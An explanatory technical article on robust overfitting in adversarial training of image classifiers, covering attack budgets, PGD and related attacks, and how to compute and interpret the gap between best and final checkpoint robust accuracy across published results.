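# The gap between best and final robust accuracy as a measure of overfitting in adversarial training across attack budgets

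## Adversarial training, attack budgets and robust overfitting

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its answer. At every training step, an algorithm alters the training images to make the model fail, and the model then trains on the altered images. The method works, but accuracy on attacked test images usually peaks partway through a training run and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting and measure it with the best–final gap, which is the accuracy under attack of the best model saved during the run minus that of the final model, in percentage points.

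### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies making such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model and keeps the altered sample close to the original by some measure of distance. Most of the attacks that matter here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. Researchers deliberately grant the attacker this much knowledge to test a model against the worst case.

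The changes can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label a well-known network gave a photograph by shifting the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explained that small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even when ε is small, and images have thousands of inputs.

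To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a distance and a limit. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, the starting point is an image x that the model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is then any valid image z that lies within distance ε of x and that the model puts in a different class. The limit ε is the attack budget. It means nothing until one also states the distance, and two distances dominate the literature:

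- The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value in the image.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line length.

CIFAR-10, the standard small benchmark, consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to put it between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

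An ℓ2 budget works differently, because the attacker can choose how to spread it. With a budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, an attacker could move one value by 128 levels and leave the rest untouched, or move all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each. A change that uses the full 8 levels everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside that budget. Values of ε in different norms are therefore not on one scale and can't be ranked by size.

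A few budgets have become conventional. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the four settings of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models: ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 for CIFAR-100 (similar images in a hundred classes), and ℓ∞ at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. The training budget applies when the developer makes training examples, and the test budget applies when someone evaluates the trained model. The two budgets are often equal but can differ.

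### The training objective and the attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on the training images, the loss L being a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem. For N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective becomes:

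minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δᵢ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss on each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even in these worst cases. If we could solve the inner problem exactly and the loss on an image were still low enough, no change within the budget could alter the network's answer for that image. In practice nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, and the quality of that approximation will matter later on.

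The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ budget it repeats one update:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾; θ), y)) ]

The attack starts from the original image, usually with a little random noise inside the budget. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and each value moves by a fixed step α. The projection Π then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1. PGD-10 takes ten such steps, commonly with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. At that setting, four steps in one direction move a value from the original to the limit, and the other six allow the attack to change direction.

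Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD's simple search was good enough. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. However, they tested only particular networks and did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that PGD fails to reach.

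Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the whole budget ε, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), using a multi-step attack on every batch makes training take about ten times as much computation as usual. A one-step attack avoids most of that extra computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks.

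*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a different training loss, TRADES. The paper splits robust error into natural error, from images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, from images that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. The loss has a term for each. The first rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its perturbed copy. A weight sets the balance between them.

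AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks used to evaluate robustness. Croce and Hein built it because plain PGD can overstate robustness, for instance when its fixed step size is badly chosen or when the loss is so flat that the gradients vanish. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. The user has no settings to tune, which makes results from different papers easier to compare.

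### The usual training run

Most published measurements of robust overfitting use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and networks from two convolutional families. ResNet-18, often used in a variant called PreActResNet-18, has 18 layers and shortcut connections that skip over some of them. Wide ResNets have the same kind of shortcuts but many more channels in each layer, which makes them more accurate but slower to train.

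The training recipe varies little. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), using stochastic gradient descent on batches of 128 images. They started the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, at 0.1 and cut it tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. For ℓ∞ training, they used a PGD-10 attack with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.

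During such a run, the training program regularly saves a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, typically after each epoch. Each checkpoint can be tested later as a separate model. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy under a stated attack and on a stated dataset. The final checkpoint is the model at the end of training, though some papers instead report an average over the last few epochs.

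### The discovery of robust overfitting

In ordinary image classification, the choice between the best and final checkpoints hardly matters. Large networks can reach zero error on their training images, effectively memorising them, without any obvious harm to their accuracy on new ones. Practitioners therefore train for as long as they can. Many save the best checkpoint out of habit, but Rice and colleagues point out that it usually comes from near the end of the run.

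They found that adversarial training behaves differently. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet at ε = 8/255, robust test error dropped sharply just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and reached 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, even though robust training error kept falling throughout. The best checkpoint classified 56.8% of the attacked test images correctly and the final model 48.6%, a best–final gap of 8.2 points, or roughly 820 of the 10,000 test images.

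The drop in robust accuracy shows up only when one attacks images that the network has not trained on. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the second half of the run, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the end, and robust accuracy on the training images was still improving.

The timing suggested that the learning rate was responsible, so Rice and colleagues tried replacing the two abrupt cuts with several gentler schedules. These produced smoother curves, but robust error still began to rise, and the best checkpoint was worse than under the abrupt schedule. They also saw robust overfitting with ℓ2 budgets, with TRADES and with FGSM training, and on three other datasets (CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers), which made it hard to attribute to a single unlucky configuration.

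TRADES was then regarded as a clear advance on plain PGD training, and Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for it. Plain PGD training reached 43.2% at its best checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress of the preceding years had come from the choice of when to stop training, and less from changes to the method.

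Goodfellow and colleagues had already used early stopping in 2014, when they trained on FGSM examples of handwritten digits. They noticed that error on clean validation images had levelled off while error on attacked ones had not, so they used the error on attacked images to decide how long to train. The 2020 paper showed how large the effect was and gave evidence that it was general.

Robust overfitting still occurs in recent work. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs and found it most robust at epoch 108, soon after the learning rate usually drops. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still describe adversarial training as the most effective empirical defence, but robustness in their standard PGD run also peaks early and then declines. *When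 Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that the newer Muon optimiser speeds up early training, but in several runs the last checkpoint is much less robust than the best one.

Peak robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen a great deal since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 46%. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard reaches 75.28% at the same 8/255 budget, under the stricter AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. A high peak and a small gap are separate results, and a paper can report either without the other.

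The 8.2-point gap is the difference between the lowest error seen on the test set and an average over five epochs, both under PGD-10. Other choices would have given a somewhat different number. The same method can also have a large gap in one setting and a small one in another. Wei and colleagues, for example, saw much milder overfitting with a training budget of 2/255 than with 8/255. The gap measures a loss of robustness to one attack at one budget, and further tests are needed to determine whether the final model has also become weaker against attacks that were not used in its training.

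## Computing the gap for one training run

The best–final gap compares two checkpoints from the same run. Write R(θ) for the robust accuracy of a network with weights θ, under a stated attack and budget, on a stated set of test images. The gap is then:

G = R(θ_best) − R(θ_final)

A positive gap means the model lost robustness after its peak. The gap also equals the final checkpoint's robust error minus the best checkpoint's.

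### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside some of the training images as a validation set. Fix the budget, the learning rate schedule, the number of epochs, the selection attack (which picks the best checkpoint) and the evaluation attack (which produces the reported numbers).
2. Train to the end of the schedule and save a checkpoint after every epoch.
3. Run the selection attack on the validation images for each checkpoint and record the robust accuracy. The attack has to start afresh each time, because changes that fool one set of weights often fail against another.
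4. Take the checkpoint with the highest validation robust accuracy as the best.
5. Take the last checkpoint as the final one, or average the results of the last few epochs. Decide which before looking at the results.
6. Run the evaluation attack on the test images for both, with the same images, budget, number of steps and number of random restarts.
7. Subtract, and report the two accuracies along with the gap.

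The selection attack is usually a fast attack such as PGD-10, because it has to run once per epoch. Attacking 1,000 validation images takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to attack the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so it adds little to the run's total. AutoAttack is too slow to run every epoch, and most researchers run it only on the two checkpoints they have already chosen.

The selection attack should still resemble the threat used in the evaluation. Developers who train a model against several norms at once care about union robust accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends selecting such models' checkpoints by union robust accuracy rather than by clean accuracy or robust accuracy in a single norm. Clean accuracy would be a particularly bad guide, because in the CIFAR-10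 run described above it was still rising slowly at the end and would have favoured a late, overfitted checkpoint.

### Conventions in published papers

Papers compute the gap in different ways. Rice and colleagues compared the lowest test error with a five-epoch average. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy under PGD-10 with the last checkpoint. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, they measured 52.64% at the best checkpoint and 44.92% at the last, a gap of 7.72 points. They then ran stronger attacks, including AutoAttack, on the same two checkpoints. Their AutoAttack gap is therefore the drop in accuracy from the best PGD-10 checkpoint to the last one, and some other checkpoint may have done better under AutoAttack.

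The sign of the gap also varies between papers. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) subtracted the best accuracy from the last in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, so their −9.02 is a loss of 9.02 points. Stutz, Hein and Schiele also printed losses as negative numbers in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, although they worked with robust error. The "Diff." column in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) gives the difference between training and test accuracy, not between best and final accuracy.

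| Source | Best checkpoint chosen on | Final result | Printed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Test images, PGD-10 | Mean of last five epochs | Final error minus best error; a loss is positive |
| Dong and colleagues | Test images, PGD-10 | Last checkpoint | Best accuracy minus final accuracy; a loss is positive |
| Wang and colleagues | Validation images, PGD-40 | Last epoch | Last accuracy minus best accuracy; a loss is negative |
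| Stutz and colleagues | 500 test images, PGD-7, every fifth epoch | Last epoch | Best error minus final error; a loss is negative |
| Singla and colleagues | 10% of the training images | Last checkpoint | Final training accuracy minus final test accuracy |

Some printed differences are wrong, so it is safer to recompute the difference from the two accuracies than to copy it. Under the C&W attack, Dong and colleagues list accuracies of 50.11% and 43.63% with a difference of 7.48, but the correct figure is 6.48. Wang and colleagues print +0.03 for a fall from 65.66% to 65.63%. In their main results, Rice and colleagues list the gap under ℓ2 regularisation as 55.2, which is actually the final error.

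### Negative gaps

If the same attack and images are used to select the best checkpoint and to measure robust accuracy, the gap can't be negative, because the final checkpoint is one of the candidates. This also holds when the final accuracy is an average over the last five epochs, since that average can't exceed the maximum.

The gap can be negative when selection and measurement use different images or different attacks. Wang and colleagues trained ten models with different amounts of generated training data. Under PGD-40, they defined the best result as the highest accuracy at any point in training, so no model finished above its best. Under AutoAttack, they tested only the checkpoint selected with PGD, and three of the ten models finished slightly higher. With a million generated images, for example, AutoAttack accuracy was 63.35% at the selected checkpoint and 63.50% at the end of training.

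*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 55.77% at the best checkpoint and 56.03% at the end for the training method ReBAT, which is another small negative gap. A gap of −0.15 or −0.26 points is best read as zero. The run shows no measurable loss, and the selected checkpoint happened to do slightly worse on the test images than on the data used to select it.

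### Selecting on held-out images

Choosing the best checkpoint by its test accuracy makes that accuracy a less reliable estimate of how the model will do on images that played no part in building it. If a researcher tries 200 checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest test accuracy, part of that score is luck with those particular images. The problem gets worse when the researcher also picks the training settings by test accuracy, and it favours methods whose accuracy varies a lot from epoch to epoch.

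To measure the effect of choosing the best checkpoint on test data, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest, and chose the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on the held-out images. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The difference of 0.2 points is about 20 of the 10,000 test images. Their table of mitigation methods lists the 46.9% in the "final" column, although it is the error of the validation-selected checkpoint, not the error at the end of training.

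A validation set of 1,000 images is enough because it only has to reject checkpoints that are several points worse than the peak. At an accuracy near 53%, the standard error is about 1.6 points on 1,000 images, compared with 0.5 points on 10,000. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) warns that the random error of a small validation set can mislead the decision to stop, while a larger set leaves fewer images for training. Here, 1,000 images can't reliably rank the few checkpoints near the peak, but those checkpoints are so similar that choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy very little.

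The experiment covers one network on one dataset, so the loss may not be 0.2 points elsewhere. But it removes the main excuse for selecting on test data, and Rice and colleagues urged other researchers to use validation sets. Some now do. For each training method, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for both the checkpoint chosen on a held-out set and the last checkpoint. Stutz and colleagues compromised by selecting checkpoints on the last 500 test images and measuring robust accuracy on the first 1,000. The two sets don't overlap, but both are small.

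### The upward bias of the best checkpoint

Robust accuracy fluctuates slightly between epochs, even without a trend. The best robust accuracy is the maximum of many noisy values, so noise tends to inflate it. The final accuracy is not selected this way, so the gap is biased upward.

The bias can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose robust accuracy has levelled off at an average μ, and each epoch's value differs from μ by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum of n epochs is μ + cₙσ, where cₙ is about 1.16 for 5 epochs, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200. The final result has an expected value of μ, whether it is one epoch or an average of five, so the expected gap is cₙσ.

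For a plateau of 50 independent epochs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the expected gap is 2.25 × 0.4, or 0.9 points, even without overfitting. That standard deviation is realistic, because Rice and colleagues measured 0.41 over the last five epochs of their main CIFAR-10 run. But neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so 50 real epochs behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The bias is therefore usually less than 0.9 points, though a reported gap of half a point may still be entirely noise.

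The bias matters much less for a large gap. A gap of 8.2 points is 20 times the standard deviation of 0.41, too large to arise by chance over any plausible number of epochs. When a run has a sharp peak, only a few epochs near the top could plausibly have the highest measured accuracy. With five such epochs and the same noise, the bias would be about 0.5 points.

Selecting the checkpoint on a validation set removes only the part of the bias that comes from fluctuations specific to the test images. The weights also change between epochs, and some epochs produce a more robust model than their neighbours. Selecting on a validation set tends to pick those epochs, so the gap can still be positive on a flat plateau. To separate a lasting decline from this fluctuation, one can compare the average accuracy over several epochs around the peak with the average over the same number of epochs at the end.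 Plotting the whole curve also helps. Rice and colleagues plotted ten-epoch averages for ImageNet because the raw curves were so noisy.

Their experiment with extra unlabelled data shows that the gap can be misleading on its own. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional photographs and trained on these together with CIFAR-10, a form of semi-supervised learning. The lowest robust test error was 40.2% and the average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, a gap of 6.9 points. Ordinary adversarial training had a similar gap of 8.2 points, but the standard deviation over the last five epochs was about ten times as large with the extra data, at 4.32 points.

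Rice and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to this variance and saw no severe overfitting. The smoothed test curve was fairly flat, while individual epochs ranged over almost 10 points even after the training error had settled. The formula above supports their reading. A gap of 6.9 is 1.6 standard deviations, which is the expected gap when the best epoch is chosen from only about 11 independent epochs on a plateau. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from just five values, but a run of this kind has far more than 11 epochs.

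Choosing a good checkpoint was still worthwhile in that run. The error of 40.2% was the lowest that Rice and colleagues reached with this network, and an arbitrary late epoch would probably have been several points worse. The gap measured how much careful selection could gain, but was a poor measure of how much robustness the model had lost through longer training.

### Sampling error from the test images

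Even with both checkpoints fixed, the gap depends on which test images the dataset happens to contain. The two accuracies come from the same images, so one should compute the standard error from the images on which the checkpoints disagree. Let b be the share of images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack and the final one does not, and let c be the share for which the reverse is true. On n images:

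G = b − c

standard error of G = √[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

Suppose 12% of 10,000 test images are lost and 4% are gained between the best and final checkpoints. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of √[(0.16 − 0.0064) / 10,000] = 0.0039, or about 0.4 points. With only 1,000 test images, the same shares would give a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Lee and Chung published real counts of this kind for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten random seeds (repeated runs with different random starting conditions). They compared the most robust checkpoint with the last one under PGD-20:

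| Training method | Lost | Gained | Gap | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.21% | 3.30% | 6.91 points | 0.36 points |
| TRADES | 7.32% | 3.72% | 3.60 points | 0.33 points |

The last two columns follow from the formulas above, applied to one run with 10,000 test images. If we treated the two PGD accuracies as coming from separate sets of images, the standard error would be 0.69 points, almost twice as large. That would overstate the uncertainty, because 86% of the images have the same outcome at both checkpoints. The gap is also a net figure. With PGD training, about one test image in ten stopped being robust, but gains on other images offset almost a third of that loss.

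Computing the paired error requires saving the outcome for every image at both checkpoints. This takes little effort, but most papers publish only the two accuracies.

The paired error covers only the choice of test images. It doesn't correct the bias from picking a maximum or include the variation between training runs. In Lee and Chung's ten PGD runs, the share of lost images had a standard deviation of 0.57 points between seeds. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models five times and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points in AutoAttack accuracy, but they did not have the resources to repeat every experiment. Many published gaps come from a single run, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two such gaps means little.

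### The learning rate schedule and the length of the run

The gap also depends on when training ends. If the standard run ended at epoch 101, just after the first learning rate cut, the best and final checkpoints would be almost the same and the gap would be close to zero. The run would have ended before overfitting began, so the small gap would not show that the training method was any better at resisting it.

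The original TRADES schedule cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ends at epoch 100, and the published code stops even earlier, at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 with TRADES on the 100-epoch schedule, its robust test accuracy did not decline. On the standard 200-epoch schedule, the same network trained with the same loss did overfit. They concluded that the short schedule amounts to early stopping, and that the network's small size also helped in this case.

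The smoother schedules that Rice and colleagues compared with the standard piecewise one, with its two abrupt cuts, were these:

- The multiple-decay schedule lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs.
- The linear schedule holds the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowers it steadily to 0.01 over the next 50 and keeps it there for the last 50.
- The cosine schedule follows a smooth curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs.
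- The cyclic schedule rises from zero to 0.2 during the first two fifths of the run and then falls back to zero.

With most of these schedules, the best checkpoint came well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule was the exception, with its best checkpoint close to the last epoch. Extending that schedule to 300 epochs gave a curve of similar shape, but both the best and the final model were less robust.

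A carefully timed cyclic schedule can eliminate the gap. Rice and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples for 50 epochs with such a schedule and ended with a robust error of 53.22%. With a 200-epoch piecewise schedule, the same kind of training reached a best robust error of 53.7% but finished at 59.8%, a gap of 6.1 points. Peak robustness is about the same in both cases, and the difference in the gaps comes almost entirely from the schedule. Too few epochs on the cyclic schedule leave the model undertrained, and too many cause it to overfit.

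A longer run doesn't always produce a larger gap. Wang and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on the original CIFAR-10 images with a cosine-shaped schedule. In the 400-epoch run, robust accuracy peaked at 55.23% at epoch 86 and ended at 46.21%, a gap of 9.02 points. In the 800-epoch run, it peaked at 53.86% at epoch 88 and ended at 45.75%, a gap of 8.11 points. The longer run was less robust at both checkpoints, and its gap was smaller because its peak dropped by more than its final accuracy.

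The best robust accuracy also depends on the learning rate schedule. Rice and colleagues varied the learning rates before and after the first cut and obtained best robust errors from 46.0% to 51.0% for the same network and attack. On SVHN, where they started with a lower rate of 0.01, overfitting began before the first cut, so it does not always begin around epoch 100.

A gap is hard to interpret without the schedule, the number of epochs and the epoch of the best checkpoint. A run meant to test whether a method overfits should continue until robust accuracy on the training images levels off. If the run ends earlier, a small gap shows only that the model had not lost much robustness by then.

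### The train–test robust gap

Another common measure of overfitting compares training images with test images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust generalisation gap, called the train–test robust gap here, for an attack A as:

Gap_A = RobAcc_train − RobAcc_test

Both accuracies come from the same checkpoint under the same attack, which in that paper is PGD-10 unless otherwise stated. The train–test robust gap measures how much of a model's robustness on its training images fails to carry over to new ones. It can be computed from one checkpoint, while the best–final gap requires two checkpoints but no evaluation on training images.

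The two can differ greatly in size, as these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show. The test columns give robust accuracy at the best and final checkpoints, and the training column is for the final checkpoint.

| Run | Training images | Test, best | Test, final | Train–test robust gap | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, stepwise schedule | 89.3% | 45.4% | 37.2% | 52.1 points | 8.2 points |
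| Stutz and colleagues, cyclic schedule | 64.6% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 18.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Singla and colleagues, standard network | 82.46% | 51.06% | 49.25% | 33.21 points | 1.81 points |

The 8.2 points in the top row match the main result of Rice and colleagues by coincidence. Stutz and colleagues used a different network and evaluated it with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. The bottom row shows how the "Diff." column mentioned earlier can mislead. A reader who took 33.21 for a best–final gap would overstate the loss of robustness by a factor of 18.

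Between the best and final checkpoints, the train–test robust gap grows by the increase in robust accuracy on the training images plus the best–final gap. Much of the growth can therefore come from improvement on the training images, without any loss of robust accuracy on the test images. In the cyclic run, the model's final robust accuracy was 18.2 points higher on training images than on test images, but its test robust accuracy had not fallen from its peak. A large train–test gap indicates that the model has fitted its training images much better than new ones, but it is not enough to determine whether stopping earlier would have helped.

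Using both measures also helps distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the model has lost its robustness on those images too, whereas robust overfitting doesn't show up on them. With catastrophic overfitting, the best–final gap is therefore large, while the train–test gap under the stronger attack can be small.

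### Robust loss and robust error

Some papers plot the robust loss, which is the average cross-entropy loss on attacked images. For each image this is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Robust error depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, so the two don't always rise and fall together. Suppose an attacked image is already misclassified and the probability of its correct class falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The loss on that image rises from 1.6 to 4.6, but the robust error doesn't change.

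Stutz and colleagues found that overfitting looks more severe in the loss than in the error. In their standard run, the robust test loss climbed to about 4. A classifier that assigned equal probability to all ten classes would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Most of the excess came from images the network misclassified with high confidence, although the loss also rose on images it classified correctly. From the loss curves, they concluded that every schedule they tried leads to robust overfitting, including the cyclic schedule, whose best–final gap in robust error was zero.

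A rising test loss can thus be a sign of overfitting that the best–final gap doesn't detect. It shows that the network's confidence is becoming less trustworthy, which matters to anyone who uses the predicted probabilities. But it is a poor substitute for the gap for measuring how many more images an attacker can now get misclassified. Stutz and colleagues observed that lowering a loss far above 2.3 often has little effect on robust error. They also warn against estimating the loss with AutoAttack, which stops at the first misclassification instead of searching for the change that raises the loss most.

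The choice between loss and accuracy also affects which checkpoint counts as the best. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a general study of checkpoint selection, compares selection by validation loss with selection by the metric the researcher finally reports, partly because a training loss may not track that metric. The two can clearly diverge in adversarial training, so a gap in robust accuracy should start from the checkpoint with the highest validation robust accuracy. Selecting by the lowest robust loss may pick a different epoch, and the gap would then no longer measure the fall from peak robust accuracy.

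## Comparing mitigation methods by their gap

Papers on robust overfitting usually report each method's robust accuracy at the best and final checkpoints, and the difference between the two. They often present the difference as the main result, but it can mislead on its own, because a small gap can come from either a very robust final model or a weak best one. A useful table also needs a row for early-stopped PGD training, which any new method has to beat.

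### Early stopping as the baseline

Early stopping here means keeping the best checkpoint of an otherwise unchanged run. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to show how much early stopping can affect a comparison between methods. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end of the longer schedule, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last, a gap of 6.5 points.

They then early-stopped plain PGD training on the same Wide ResNet and tested the model with the same 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. The model's robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper. Their own version of the attack was a little stronger and gave 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES, so PGD training still had the lower error. Comparing early-stopped TRADES with fully trained PGD, which had a robust error of 51.4%, would have made TRADES look about 8 points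 better.

Rice and colleagues also tested four standard remedies for overfitting on a PreActResNet-18, each at its best setting:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation add a penalty to the loss for large weights, using their absolute values or their squares.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.

The table converts their robust errors to robust accuracies.

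| Method | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 regularisation | 51.4% | 47.0% | 4.4 points |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 53.6% | 44.8% | 8.8 points |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% | 2.1 points |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% | 2.8 points |

Early stopping alone reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a validation set, higher than every number in the final column. The remedies also did little for peak robustness. In the best column, three of them came within half a point of the 53.3% that the unregularised network reached at its best test checkpoint, and ℓ1 regularisation fell about 2 points short.

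The two weight penalties show why the gap should be read alongside best and final robust accuracy. The gap under ℓ1 is half the gap under ℓ2, a reduction of 4.4 points, but only half of that reduction comes from a more robust final model. The other half comes from a less robust best model. Rice and colleagues found that neither penalty could remove robust overfitting completely without over-regularising the network, that is, constraining it so tightly that it can no longer learn the task well.

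Adding early stopping to these remedies brought no significant further gain. The one exception was the training on extra unlabelled images described earlier.

### Softer training targets

Image classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. Dong and colleagues argued that such labels are too confident for some attacked images, especially those near a decision boundary. Late in training, the network memorises these labels and becomes less robust on new images.

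Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average pᵢ of the network's predictions for each training image and updates it every epoch:

pᵢ ← η pᵢ + (1 − η) f(xᵢ; θ)

With η = 0.9, the average changes slowly. The training objective then penalises predictions on the attacked image that differ from this average:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of { L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + w · ‖f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ) − p̂ᵢ‖² }

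Here p̂ᵢ is pᵢ rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1, and the weight w rises gradually to 30. Suppose the running average gives the correct class of a difficult image a probability of 0.4. If the network memorised the label and raised that probability to 0.99, the cross-entropy loss would fall by about 0.9, but the penalty on that class alone would be 30 × 0.59², or about 10. A sudden jump in confidence on an image that has been difficult for many epochs would therefore increase the total loss. For easy images, the average is already close to the one-hot label, so the penalty has little effect.

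Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined distillation with weight averaging in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. They smoothed the network's outputs by training it to match those of an already trained network, and smoothed its weights by averaging them over the course of training. Across several datasets and training methods, they reported gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy.

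Dong and colleagues compared both approaches with three others on a ResNet-18. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the rest, self-adaptive training also softens the labels, and co-teaching trains two networks that filter out suspect training images for each other. These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD-10:

| Method | Best | Final | Best–final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
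| PGD training | 52.64% | 44.92% | 7.72 points |
| Label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 4.80 points |
| Co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 0.75 points |
| Self-adaptive training | 53.81% | 53.31% | 0.50 points |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 54.89% | 53.80% | 1.09 points |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 0.96 points |

Self-adaptive training has the smallest gap, but temporal ensembling is more robust at both the best and final checkpoints. Co-teaching has a smaller gap than temporal ensembling, but its peak robust accuracy is lower than that of ordinary PGD training. Dong and colleagues attributed this lower peak to the training images that co-teaching discards.

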